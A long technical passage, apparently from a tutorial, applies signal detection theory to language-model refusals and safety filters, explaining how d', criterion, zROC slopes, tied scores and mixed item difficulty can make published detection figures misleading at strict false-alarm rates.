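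Two d' values are comparable only if they refer to the same signal. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, applies the same formulas to models' predictions of their own refusals. The signal in that study is an upcoming refusal, whether or not the request is harmful, so a high d' would indicate that a model predicts its own refusals well, not that it detects harm well.

### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

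The largest study of refusal in these terms is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, by Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth. They studied what a system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to a chat model, changes when it alters how often the model refuses. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with its own priority. For example, "Answer" prompts favour direct help, "Refuse" prompts favour preventing harm, and "Evidence" prompts discourage guessing. Each family had three wordings at each of three levels of clarity: a vague statement of the priority, explicit conditions for applying it, and explicit conditions with a fallback for uncertain cases.

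Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Because of cost, the analysis covers only 28 to 30 requests for each of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, sorted each response into one of six categories without access to the request. Only explicit refusal counted as a flag.

The paper then used partial eta squared to measure how much of the variation in d' and c each factor explained. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

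| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Models differed widely in both d' and c, while prompts mainly changed c. Mean c was 0.553 under Answer prompts and 0.302 under Refuse prompts, and it was lower under Refuse prompts for all 13 models. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. Over the three levels of clarity, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis with only the ten open-weight models, the family effects were 0.063 on d' and 0.360 on c, so the result does not depend on the small frontier samples.

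Those samples do undermine the ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with a d' of 4.08 and GPT-6 Astra second with 3.14. The 28 requests that all 13 models share include only eight unsafe ones, so missing one lowers a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The ROC curves in the paper don't independently support the ranking either. The authors drew each curve from the equal-variance formula, using the model's average d', and computed its AUC from the same number. Gemini's AUC of 0.998 is therefore its d' converted to another scale, and the paper describes the curves as summaries, not measured threshold sweeps.

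The contrast between the two columns of effect sizes is also smaller than it looks. Across prompt families, c spans 0.25 and d' spans at least 0.21, from 2.46 under Answer to 2.25 under Evidence. Since d' is the difference between two z values and c is half their sum, independent errors of equal size in z(H) and z(F) give d' twice the standard deviation of c. A shift of a given size therefore explains a smaller share of the variation in d' than in c. The criterion effect is still two to three times larger in practice, because a change of 0.25 in c moves both z values by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d' moves each by about 0.1.

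### Did "Answer" prompts improve detection?

Answer prompts do not fit the simple account, because they gave both the strictest criterion and a significantly higher d' than Evidence and Clarify prompts. Taken literally, this result means that telling a model to be helpful made it better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

Unequal variance could produce this pattern even if detection ability did not change. This explanation is an inference from the published averages, and Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test it. Suppose prompts only move a threshold along one zROC line, z(H) = a + s·z(F). Then d' = a − (1 − s)·z(F). A stricter threshold makes z(F) more negative, so if the slope s is below 1, the computed d' rises as the model becomes less willing to refuse.

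The averages show how much of the Answer effect a slope below 1 could explain. Under Answer prompts, z(H) is 0.68 and z(F) is −1.78. The paper doesn't report c for Evidence prompts, but it must lie between the extremes of 0.302 and 0.553. For the Answer and Evidence results to fall on one line, the slope s would have to be about 0.4 or lower, which means the standard deviation of scores would be at least 2.5 times as large for unsafe requests as for safe ones. With a milder slope of 0.8, the shift in criterion would account for at most 0.06 of the 0.21 difference in d'. The clarity results are evidence against a slope below 1, since d' was slightly higher at the most lenient level. A slope below 1 may therefore contribute to the Answer effect, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

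The obvious test is whether Refuse prompts, which had the most lenient criterion, also had a low d'. The paper's text does not give that d', and its appendix tables list d' by model and effect sizes by subset, but not d' or c for each prompt family.

The coding of responses may matter more. Clarify prompts raised the share of responses that asked for clarification from 32% to 47%, and several Evidence prompts also tell the model to ask when something is missing. If a model responds to an unsafe request with a question, the analysis counts a miss, even if the model asked because it had detected the danger. This would lower d' for Clarify and Evidence, the two families that scored below Answer. The boundary between refusal and safe help is also uncertain. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the frontier models, and the automated label matched only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe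 help. It classed most of the others as compliance and six as refusals.

### Separating the two by experiment

Two operating points can show a real change in detection if one has both more hits and fewer false alarms, because no single ROC curve passes through both. Liu and colleagues added either a mild or a strong instruction about restraint to the system prompts of three models. With the strong version, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly stopped on fewer tasks (9.5%, against 14.5% with the mild one) and had a higher implied hit rate (69% against 62%). The strong version listed the specific problems to check for, which may have helped the model recognise them, but each task was run only once, so sampling error could account for part of the difference. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same instructions moved c from 0.01 to −0.65 and left d' between 1.73 and 1.79, while wrong stops rose from 19% to 41% of tasks.

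A setting expected to move only the criterion may also change sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changed both, not just the criterion as expected. This happened because the answer being judged was itself generated at that temperature. A filter that reads a fixed text does not have this problem, but a chat model whose own response counts as the flag may.

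The most direct check is to measure how a model ranks items separately from what it decides. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* does this for models deciding whether to act. The researchers first pushed a model's internal activations in a direction associated with answering "yes", then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. In four models, the training made action more likely on every external benchmark scored. On the five benchmarks where they could also compute an AUC from the answer probabilities, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Because the AUC does not assume equal variance, its stability is better evidence of a pure criterion shift than a stable d' would be. Gupta and Tanwisuth's data cannot provide this evidence because refusal labels do not include scores.

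## Unequal variance: when d' changes with the threshold

A tester who has the score of every item can use the binormal model to estimate how much the spreads of safe and harmful scores differ, rather than assume they are equal. The model adds one parameter, σ, to the equal-variance model. Safe scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ. As before, the scores need this form only on some common scale. If σ is 1, the model is the equal-variance model and m is d'.

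### The zROC line and d_a

Let t be the threshold. The safe curve is the same as before, so z(F) = −t. The harmful mean lies m − t above the threshold, which is (m − t)/σ harmful standard deviations, and so z(H) = (m − t)/σ. Replacing −t with z(F) gives

z(H) = m/σ + (1/σ) × z(F).

Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, the zROC. Its slope s is 1/σ, and its height where z(F) = 0 is m/σ. A slope below 1 means that harmful scores are more spread out than safe ones, and a slope above 1 means the reverse.

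One-point d' on this line is the expression used earlier for the Answer prompts, with m/σ as the intercept:

d' = m/σ − (1 − s) × z(F).

It changes by 1 − s for each safe standard deviation that the threshold moves.

By contrast, d_a is the same at every threshold, because it is m divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, √((1 + σ²)/2). To compute d_a from an operating point, note that z(H) − s × z(F) equals m/σ, or s × m, at every point on the line. Since σ = 1/s, the root mean square equals √((1 + s²)/2)/s. On dividing m by it, the factors of s cancel:

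d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

By the same argument as under equal variance, the AUC is Φ(m/√(1 + σ²)), which is Φ(d_a/√2).

### Two filters whose curves cross

From here on, A and B are two invented filters, not the pair in the accuracy table. Filter A has m = 3 and σ = 1, so its d' is 3.00 at every threshold. Filter B has m = 5 and σ = 2.5. Its scores for harmful inputs are higher on average than A's but vary much more. Many are far above any safe score, while a few lie well inside the safe range. Its zROC line is z(H) = 2 + 0.4 × z(F).

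| False-alarm rate | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B | One-point d' of A | One-point d' of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.78 | 3.00 | 3.85 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| 4.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 3.00 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 0.999 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

B's one-point d' rises from 2.77 at a false-alarm rate of 10% to 3.85 at 0.1%, though the filter has not changed. A developer who only raised B's threshold could present the higher figure as proof of better detection. From the d' of 2.77, the equal-variance model predicts that B will catch 37% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, less than half the share it actually catches.

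The index d_a does not change with the threshold. For B, it is 2.63 in every row of the table, as long as s multiplies the false-alarm term, as derived above. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli defines s in the same way but prints the bracket as s × z(H) − z(F). For B, that version gives 2.46 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 4.46 at 0.1%, so it varies more than one-point d'. The later paper *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) has the correct form.

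But the filter with the higher d_a is not always the better choice. A has the higher d_a (3.00 to 2.63) and the higher AUC (0.983 to 0.968), yet at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it misses 54% of harmful items, while B misses 22%. The ROC curves cross where 3 + z(F) = 2 + 0.4 × z(F), at a false-alarm rate of about 4.8%. A's lead in AUC comes from the 95% of false-alarm rates above the crossing. For an operator who blocks content outright and can tolerate few false alarms, B is the better choice. A is slightly better for the first stage of a cascade, where a flag only triggers a second check and a false-alarm rate of 10% may be acceptable.

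Two versions of one filter can show a similar reversal. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before it judges improves accuracy in safety and hallucination detection but can reduce the hit rate when false alarms must be rare. A single summary of each version's whole curve would not show this drop.

Unequal variance also leaves a trace in tables of d' and c. Substituting c into the equation of the line gives

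d' = [2m/σ + 2(1 − s) × c]/(1 + s),

which for B is 2.86 + 0.86c. Someone who measured B at several thresholds, and analysed each with the equal-variance formulas, would find that d' and c were perfectly correlated. Decidables' *Unequal Variance*, an interactive tutorial, has an example in which several conditions seem to differ in both sensitivity and bias but really differ only in bias.

### When harmful scores vary less than safe ones

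With σ below 1, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose filter C has m = 2.2 and σ = 0.5, so its slope is 2 and its d_a is 2.78. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it catches 97% of harmful items and has a one-point d' of 3.12, so it beats A. At 0.1%, it catches only 4% and its d' falls to 1.31.

C fails at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% because its harmful scores lie in a narrow band around 2.2, and almost all of them fall below the threshold of 3.09. A tester who measured C at a false-alarm rate of 10% and extrapolated with the equal-variance model would expect it to catch 51% of harmful items at the strict threshold. A lenient test therefore makes C look far stronger than it is at strict thresholds, which is more dangerous for safety than making B look weaker than it is.

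### A tie that depends on the slope

The tie between gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B in Hu's results, with d' values of 2.26 and 2.25, assumes that both have a slope of 1. Suppose instead that both have a slope of 0.6. This figure is only an illustration, because Hu did not measure their slopes. The factor √(2/(1 + s²)) is then 1.213, and the calculation is:

- gpt-4.1-mini: 1.213 × (0.678 + 0.6 × 1.580) = 1.97
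- Qwen2.5-32B: 1.213 × (1.360 + 0.6 × 0.893) = 2.30

Qwen now has a clear lead. If gpt-4.1-mini's threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms as Qwen, it would catch 86% of harmful items, compared with Qwen's 91%. With a slope of 1/0.6, or 1.67, gpt-4.1-mini leads instead, by 2.41 to 2.07.

Such a tie is fragile because it depends on the slopes of the filters' ROC curves in z units. The line through the two models' operating points has a slope of 0.99. If both curves share a lower slope, the filter with more false alarms is the better detector, and if they share a higher slope, the one with fewer is better. If their slopes differ, the curves cross somewhere. The item scores that Hu released could show which case applies to these two models, but they are less useful for gpt-5.4-mini, whose interface doesn't return its answer probabilities. For that model, Hu has only the verdict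 and a stated confidence from 1 to 10.

### Slopes measured in people

Psychologists have measured slopes for decades, most often in recognition memory, where people judge whether they have seen an item before. The typical slope is about 0.8. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, defend this figure with an experiment in which people rated their confidence on a 20-point scale. The standard deviation of the ratings for new items was about 0.80 times that for studied items, and fitting the model to the ROC curve gave essentially the same ratio. The usual explanation is that studying strengthens the memory of some items more than others.

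However, the spread may reflect useful information rather than noise. *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry* (Dobbins, 2023) contrasts the noise account with one in which studied items convey more useful information than new ones. A filter's curve could be tilted for a similar reason if only some harmful prompts contain an unmistakable sign of harm.

The tilt is stronger in visual detection. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalysed 11 datasets from a total of 1,152 people who reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. Each person gave only one yes-or-no answer per trial, so the researchers used confidence ratings to obtain more thresholds. The strictest threshold counts only the most confident "yes" answers as flags, the next adds less confident ones, and the most lenient also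 includes hesitant "no" answers. The researchers then repeated the analysis with response times, treating faster answers as more confident.

The average σ was 1.52 from confidence and 1.43 from response times, equivalent to slopes of about 0.66 and 0.70. One-point d' averaged 1.85, 29% above the d_a from confidence and 36% above that from response times. People with stricter criteria had the most inflated d' values, as the formula for a slope below 1 predicts. Lenient criteria can cause the opposite error. In one of the researchers' calculated examples, with m = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, a very lenient observer has hit and false-alarm rates of 84%, so d' is zero, although d_a is 0.39. Miyoshi and colleagues titled a conference abstract on this work *Don’t use d′ for visual detection* (2026).

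Unequal variance explains only part of the gap between d' and d_a. Confidence and response times often carry less information about accuracy than the standard model implies, which lowers d_a but does not affect d'. In three of the datasets, task difficulty was also adjusted to each person's performance, and mixing easy and hard trials can increase σ. A safety test that combined blatant and subtle harmful prompts would have the same effect.

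It is unclear how far the human figures apply to filters. When people tell two patterns apart, such as upward and downward motion, ROC curves are more symmetrical and d' changes less with the threshold. Harm detection could resemble either kind of task, because a filter may detect signs of harm that safe content lacks, or it may compare signs of harm with signs that the content is safe.

### Slopes measured in language models

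*LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports a pattern in language models similar to the human one. Cacioli had three models of seven or eight billion parameters answer factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, in 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the score was the average log-probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 for the two instruction-tuned models, and 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model on the two datasets. The study tested factual answers, not harm, so it shows only that unequal variance occurs in scores from language models.

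Even that finding is less uniform than it looks. Cacioli also fitted the binormal model by maximum likelihood, which should give the same s as the slope of the line. For the base model on the TriviaQA dataset, the slope is 0.78 but the fitted s is 1.17, above 1. Cacioli takes this mismatch as a sign that the scores are not quite normal. The summary measures also conflict. For Mistral-7B at a temperature of 1, the reported AUC of 0.713 corresponds to a d_a of 0.80, but the reported d_a is 1.97.

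Cacioli's July 2026 revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reanalysed the same trials and added a fourth model, Gemma-2. The original scoring program had marked many correct answers as wrong, especially when a model put the answer inside a longer sentence, and the revision corrects part of this error. At a temperature of 1, the slopes now run from 0.78 to 1.18 on TriviaQA and from 0.87 to 1.30 on Natural Questions. The base model has a slope above 1 on both datasets.

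The corrected labels explain little of the change in the base model's slope, which was already 1.18 on TriviaQA when the newer method was used with the old labels. The placement of the thresholds is a likelier cause. The March study divided the range of scores into 20 bins of equal width, which can leave very few answers in the outer bins. The later paper set its thresholds at evenly spaced percentiles, from the 12.5th to the 87.5th. If the zROC is curved, these two sets of thresholds will produce different slopes.

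Bends in zROCs are not unusual. Brown and Emmerich (1995), in *The effects of criterion variability on relative operating characteristics*, note that zROCs from hearing experiments often have slopes below 1 and are not strictly straight. Cacioli's later lines are very nearly straight, but only over the middle of the score range. A filter that flags one safe item in a thousand operates far outside that range, so a slope measured in the middle may not apply to it.

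### Slopes implied by harm detectors

Published figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of the slope for a harm detector. If the curve is binormal, the slope s can be calculated from the AUC and a single operating point. The line's height at z(F) = 0 equals z(AUC) × √(1 + s²), and it also equals z(H) − s × z(F) at the operating point. Usually only one positive value of s satisfies both equations.

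Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports both quantities for several detectors. Three are probes that score a prompt by comparing the model's activations with a single direction, fitted from 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested the probes on 12 small language models and public safety filters on the same prompts. One of these filters, a nine-billion-parameter guard model, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

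| Detector | AUC | Hit rate at F = 1% | Hit rate predicted by equal variance | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Probe, difference of means | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Probe, angle from a direction | 0.962 | 0.607 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Nine-billion-parameter guard model | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The three probes caught slightly more than the equal-variance model predicts from their AUCs, and the guard model caught far less. The probe figures are averages over 12 models, so their slopes are weak evidence. If the optimised probe's average hit rate were five points lower, its implied slope would be 0.97. The guard model's slope is more reliable because it stays above 1.25 for any AUC and hit rate that round to the published values. The choice of safe prompts may explain this high slope. They included 250 dangerous-sounding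 prompts from XSTest, and a filter that gives many of these high scores will have a wide spread of safe scores.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found more detectors of this kind. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four language models and 12 families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Some combinations had a high AUC but a low hit rate at a strict threshold. Under equal variance, an AUC of 0.95 implies a hit rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A hit rate well below that suggests a slope above 1 or a curve that isn't binormal.

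Using the human figure of 0.8 for a safety filter would therefore be a mistake, because it would correct d' in the right direction for some detectors and increase the error for others.

### Can shifting criteria tilt the curve?

Some psychologists doubt that an asymmetric ROC curve shows unequal variance. Rabe, Lindsay and Kliegl (2021), in *ROC Asymmetry Is Not Diagnostic of Unequal Residual Variance*, proved that equal-variance models can also produce one if the criterion and d' vary systematically between people or items. Pooling all the answers then gives an asymmetric curve, even though the variances are equal for each person judging each item. Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010), in *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*, had earlier tested whether averaging over items distorts the curves in this way.

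The part of the objection about criteria does not apply to a filter with a fixed score, because a tester who moves one threshold through stored scores applies the same threshold to every item at each point on the curve. The part about variation between items does apply, but that variation is a real cause of the tilt. Suppose that harmful items raise the score by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75 between items, on top of the ordinary standard deviation of 1. The pooled harmful scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.75² and a standard deviation of 1.25, which gives a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8.

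Memory researchers care whether that extra spread comes from noise in each judgement or from differences between items. If a filter gives the same text the same score every time, all the spread comes from differences between items. Whatever caused the curve's slope, the operator will get the hit rates it shows on that mix of content, but a different mix can have a different slope.

The objection is stronger when there is no single score. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, showed that data from an equal-variance model can look like unequal variance if people's confidence tracks their accuracy better for "yes" answers than for "no" answers. They also showed that unequal variance can look like this difference in confidence. An ROC curve built from the confidence that a chat model states after its verdict has the same ambiguity, and this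 is the only kind of curve available for gpt-5.4-mini.

Pooling decisions made under different criteria also distorts the result. If the threshold varies at random from item to item with variance v, equally for safe and harmful items, the effect is the same as adding v to both variances. Equal variances stay equal and the slope stays at 1, but d' shrinks by a factor of √(1 + v). With v = 1, filter A's d' would drop from 3.00 to 2.12. If the threshold varies more for one class than for the other, the slope changes too. This can happen when a company sets a separate threshold for each category of harm and publishes only the combined rates, or when researchers combine refusals given under different instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, each plotted operating point pools three levels of prompt clarity, and the average criterion differed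 between those levels.

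## Skewed, saturated and mixed score distributions

Allowing for unequal variances corrects d' only if the zROC is a straight line. The zROC stays straight when scores are skewed on the reported scale, as long as one rescaling would make both sets of scores normal. It bends when many items share exactly the same score, or when a test set mixes items that the filter detects easily with items that it can barely detect. Both are common in safety tests.

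### Skew that a rescaling removes

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly the reported scale can mislead. Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and scored the completions with Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a probability of toxicity. Zhou then estimated a tail index for the highest scores. A positive index indicates a heavy tail, an index near zero indicates a tail that thins out quickly, and a negative index indicates a tail with an upper limit. For Mistral-Nemo, the index was 1.21 when estimated from the top 5% of scores and −1.01 when estimated from the top 1%, so the same set of scores seemed to have both a very heavy tail and an upper limit.

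After Zhou converted the probabilities to logits, the index for the top 1% was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, and the fitted distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test. The probability scale had caused the odd shapes by squeezing a wide range of logits into the narrow space just below 1. Like the rescalings discussed earlier, converting to logits leaves the ROC curve and every d' based on it unchanged.

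Real ROC curves are often close to binormal. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) presented curves from psychology experiments and several practical fields, and found that straight lines of varying slope fitted them well in z units. In *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, Hanley (1988) argued that the binormal curve would differ too little from the true one to matter in practice, even if the scores followed another model, such as a power law or a pair of gamma distributions.

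An example with a power-law ROC curve partly supports Hanley. Suppose safe and harmful scores follow exponential distributions with means of 1 and 5. Both distributions are strongly skewed, and no single rescaling makes both exactly normal. The share of scores above a threshold t is e^(−t/mean), so the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are related by H = F^(1/5). At false-alarm rates of 50% and 10%, the hit rates are 87% and 63%, and the zROC line through these two points has a slope of 0.62. The table compares the true hit rates at stricter thresholds with those predicted from this line and from one-point d' at the 10% threshold.

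| False-alarm rate | True hit rate | Predicted from the zROC line | Predicted from one-point d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 12% | 2% |

Most of the error in the last column comes from assuming a slope of 1, and little from the skewed shape. But the line's own error grows as the threshold rises, from about a twentieth of the true hit rate to about a quarter. Hanley was writing about ratings, which supply only a few points on the curve, so a good fit to them is weak evidence of a good fit at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Walsh (1997), in *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves*, accordingly studied the effects of a wrong model and of threshold placement together.

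### Scores that tie at 0 or 1

Converting to logits widens the gap between scores of 0.98 and 0.999, but it cannot separate two items that both score exactly 1, because any rescaling gives equal scores equal values.

Ties are a particular problem for reasoning filters, language models that write out an argument before they give a verdict. The score is usually the probability of the verdict word, and the argument has often nearly determined that word already, so the score is close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a three-billion-parameter reasoning filter with ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter filter that scores a response in a single pass. On a standard set of benchmarks for harmful responses, the two had nearly the same F1 score (76.6 for the reasoning filter and 77.3 for ResponseGuard), which combines the hit rate with the share of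 flags that are correct. But 99.8% of the reasoning filter's scores were 0 or 1, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its hit rate.

d' does not reveal this. Suppose a filter has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and scores every flagged item 1 and every other item 0. Its d' is 1.04 + 1.28 = 2.32, from which the equal-variance model predicts a hit rate of about 0.50 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The operator can't reach that point by raising the threshold, because a threshold of 1 flags 10% of safe items and anything higher flags nothing. The only way to reach a 1% false-alarm rate is to drop nine flags in ten at random, which also cuts the hit rate to 0.085 and one-point d' to 0.95.

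The ROC curve of such a filter consists of two straight segments that meet at its one real operating point. The AUC is 0.875, so area d' is 1.63, while decidability is 2.27. One-point d' and decidability nearly agree, so a tester who computed only those two might wrongly take their agreement as a sign that the equal-variance model fits.

When an operator breaks ties at random, the filter keeps a share of its hits equal to the target false-alarm rate divided by the original rate. A filter that keeps a tenth of its hits at a 1% false-alarm rate is therefore consistent with random tie-breaking if its original rate was about 10%. If the original rate was 2%, the filter would keep half of its hits.

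Some ties may come from rounding. Na ran the filters in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Software that stores probabilities in this format rounds anything above roughly 0.998 to exactly 1. Recording the logits in a finer format might recover part of the order among tied scores. Averaging over repeated runs looks less promising, since regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the filter's verdicts on text.

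Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar gap between filters that read only text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a small filter without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning filter caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores were within a point of each other. Na points out that rescaling can't explain the gap, but rounding might, because it gives the same score to items that had different scores. In both comparisons the filters also differed in architecture, so neither gap can be attributed to reasoning alone.

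### One model with and without reasoning

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues removed most of that confusion in *Reasoning's Razor* by testing the same models with and without reasoning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a safety filter and tested it on nine benchmark sets. Reasoning raised its accuracy at the default threshold from 76.9% to 80.6%. However, it lowered the hit rate from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and from 19.8% to 3.7% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

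The researchers also published the reasoning mode's default operating point on each benchmark, which makes it possible to check what d' would have predicted. The d' column and the two prediction columns in the table below are calculated from those operating points. The "random order" column assumes that all flagged items have the same score and that the operator drops flags at random.

| Benchmark | H | F | d' | H at F = 1%, equal variance | H at F = 1%, random order | H at F = 1%, measured |
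|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.974 | 0.179 | 2.86 | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| ToxicChat | 0.884 | 0.067 | 2.69 | 64% | 13% | 27% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.883 | 0.079 | 2.60 | 61% | 11% | 24% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.952 | 0.248 | 2.35 | 51% | 4% | 19% |
| Aegis | 0.866 | 0.110 | 2.33 | 50% | 8% | 22% |
| BeaverTails | 0.710 | 0.143 | 1.62 | 24% | 5% | 8% |
| WildGuard, responses | 0.550 | 0.093 | 1.45 | 19% | 6% | 6% |
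| HarmBench | 0.890 | 0.441 | 1.38 | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| SafeRLHF | 0.527 | 0.238 | 0.78 | 6% | 2% | 2% |

On every benchmark, the filter caught less than half of what the equal-variance model predicts. The error is largest on XSTest, which has the highest d' of the nine and a measured hit rate of zero. On five benchmarks, the measured hit rate lies between the equal-variance prediction and the one for random order, so the scores still carried some information about which flags were correct. On the two WildGuard and SafeRLHF response sets, random order would have done about as well as the scores.

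The zeros on XSTest and HarmBench have two possible causes. Items with the same score fall on the same side of any threshold, so if more than 1% of safe items share the top score, the only threshold that meets the 1% limit on false alarms flags nothing. The filter may also have given higher scores to its false alarms than to its hits.

A zROC slope above 1 would also produce hit rates below the equal-variance prediction, but no single slope fits these results. On ToxicChat, the slope is about 3.7 between the default threshold and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 1.8 between false-alarm rates of 3% and 1%. Because the slope changes, d_a has no single value for this curve either.

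Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to scores that reasoning had pushed towards the extremes. They stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one safe prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose. Part of that rise comes from selecting items that the model ended up flagging, but the selection does not explain why the probabilities came so close to 1.

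Area d' reveals this problem in some cases but not in others. For the fine-tuned safety filter, reasoning lowered the AUC from 0.884 to 0.855, so area d' is higher for the mode without reasoning, which is also the better mode at strict thresholds. The researchers also tested whether models could detect hallucinations, meaning answers that a source text does not support. On that task, reasoning raised the AUC of the model QwQ-32B from 0.889 to 0.921 and its area d' from 1.73 to 2.00, but its hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell from 51.8% to 39.2%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate was higher with reasoning.

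Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 creates ties of another kind, because the model uses few of the available values. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's stated confidence in its safety verdicts gave an average hit rate of 10.0% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 30.6% for the probability of the verdict word. On five of the nine benchmarks, the stated confidence had a hit rate of zero at that false-alarm rate. The two scores still ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, so a score can agree closely with another over the whole range and still fail completely at low false-alarm rates. The same caution applies to the stated confidences that Hu recorded for gpt-5.4-mini.

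A second score that varies among the tied items should break some of the ties. Chegini and colleagues tried this by averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning. On a set of COVID-19 questions, again for hallucination detection, QwQ-32B's hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Reasoning did well here because its default false-alarm rate was only 2.4%, so reaching 1% meant giving up few flags. Averaging does not always improve on the better single score, though. For Qwen2.5-32B on the safety benchmarks, the average reached 33.0%, while the score without reasoning reached 36.1%.

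### Harmful items of unequal difficulty

d' can mislead even when the scores have no ties and each kind of item fits the equal-variance model perfectly. Suppose that the scores for each kind of item are normal with standard deviation 1. Safe items have a mean score of 0. Most harmful items are blatant and have a mean of 4, while the rest are subtle and have a mean of 0.5. The filter's d' is then 4 for blatant items and 0.5 for subtle ones, at any threshold. The table gives one-point d' with all harmful items pooled, for three different shares of subtle items.

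| Share of harmful items that are subtle | d' at F = 10% | d' at F = 1% | d' at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.01 | 3.65 | 3.86 |
| 20% | 2.28 | 3.06 | 3.49 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 2.31 | 2.87 |

With 20% subtle items, the pooled d' rises from 2.3 to 3.5 as the threshold becomes stricter, and no value in this range describes either group. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter catches 95% of blatant items and 3% of subtle ones, but the pooled hit rate of 77% does not show this difference. Decidability (2.35) and area d' (2.04), which use all the scores, also describe neither group.

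The subtle items cause the rise in d'. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the filter catches nearly all the blatant items but misses enough subtle ones to keep the hit rate at 84%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% makes it miss only a few more blatant items, so the hit rate drops only to 77%. Under the equal-variance model, the hit rate would fall much further, so the small drop produces a higher d', as if the filter had become better at detection.

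The index d_a does not solve this problem, because the zROC is bent. Its slope is 0.25 between false-alarm rates of 10% and 1%, and 0.68 between 0.1% and 0.01%. A line through the points at 10% and 1% predicts a hit rate of 65% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but the true hit rate is 49%. Two separate clusters of items bend the line, whereas difficulty that varies smoothly from item to item, as in the earlier example with a slope of 0.8, tilts it but keeps it straight.

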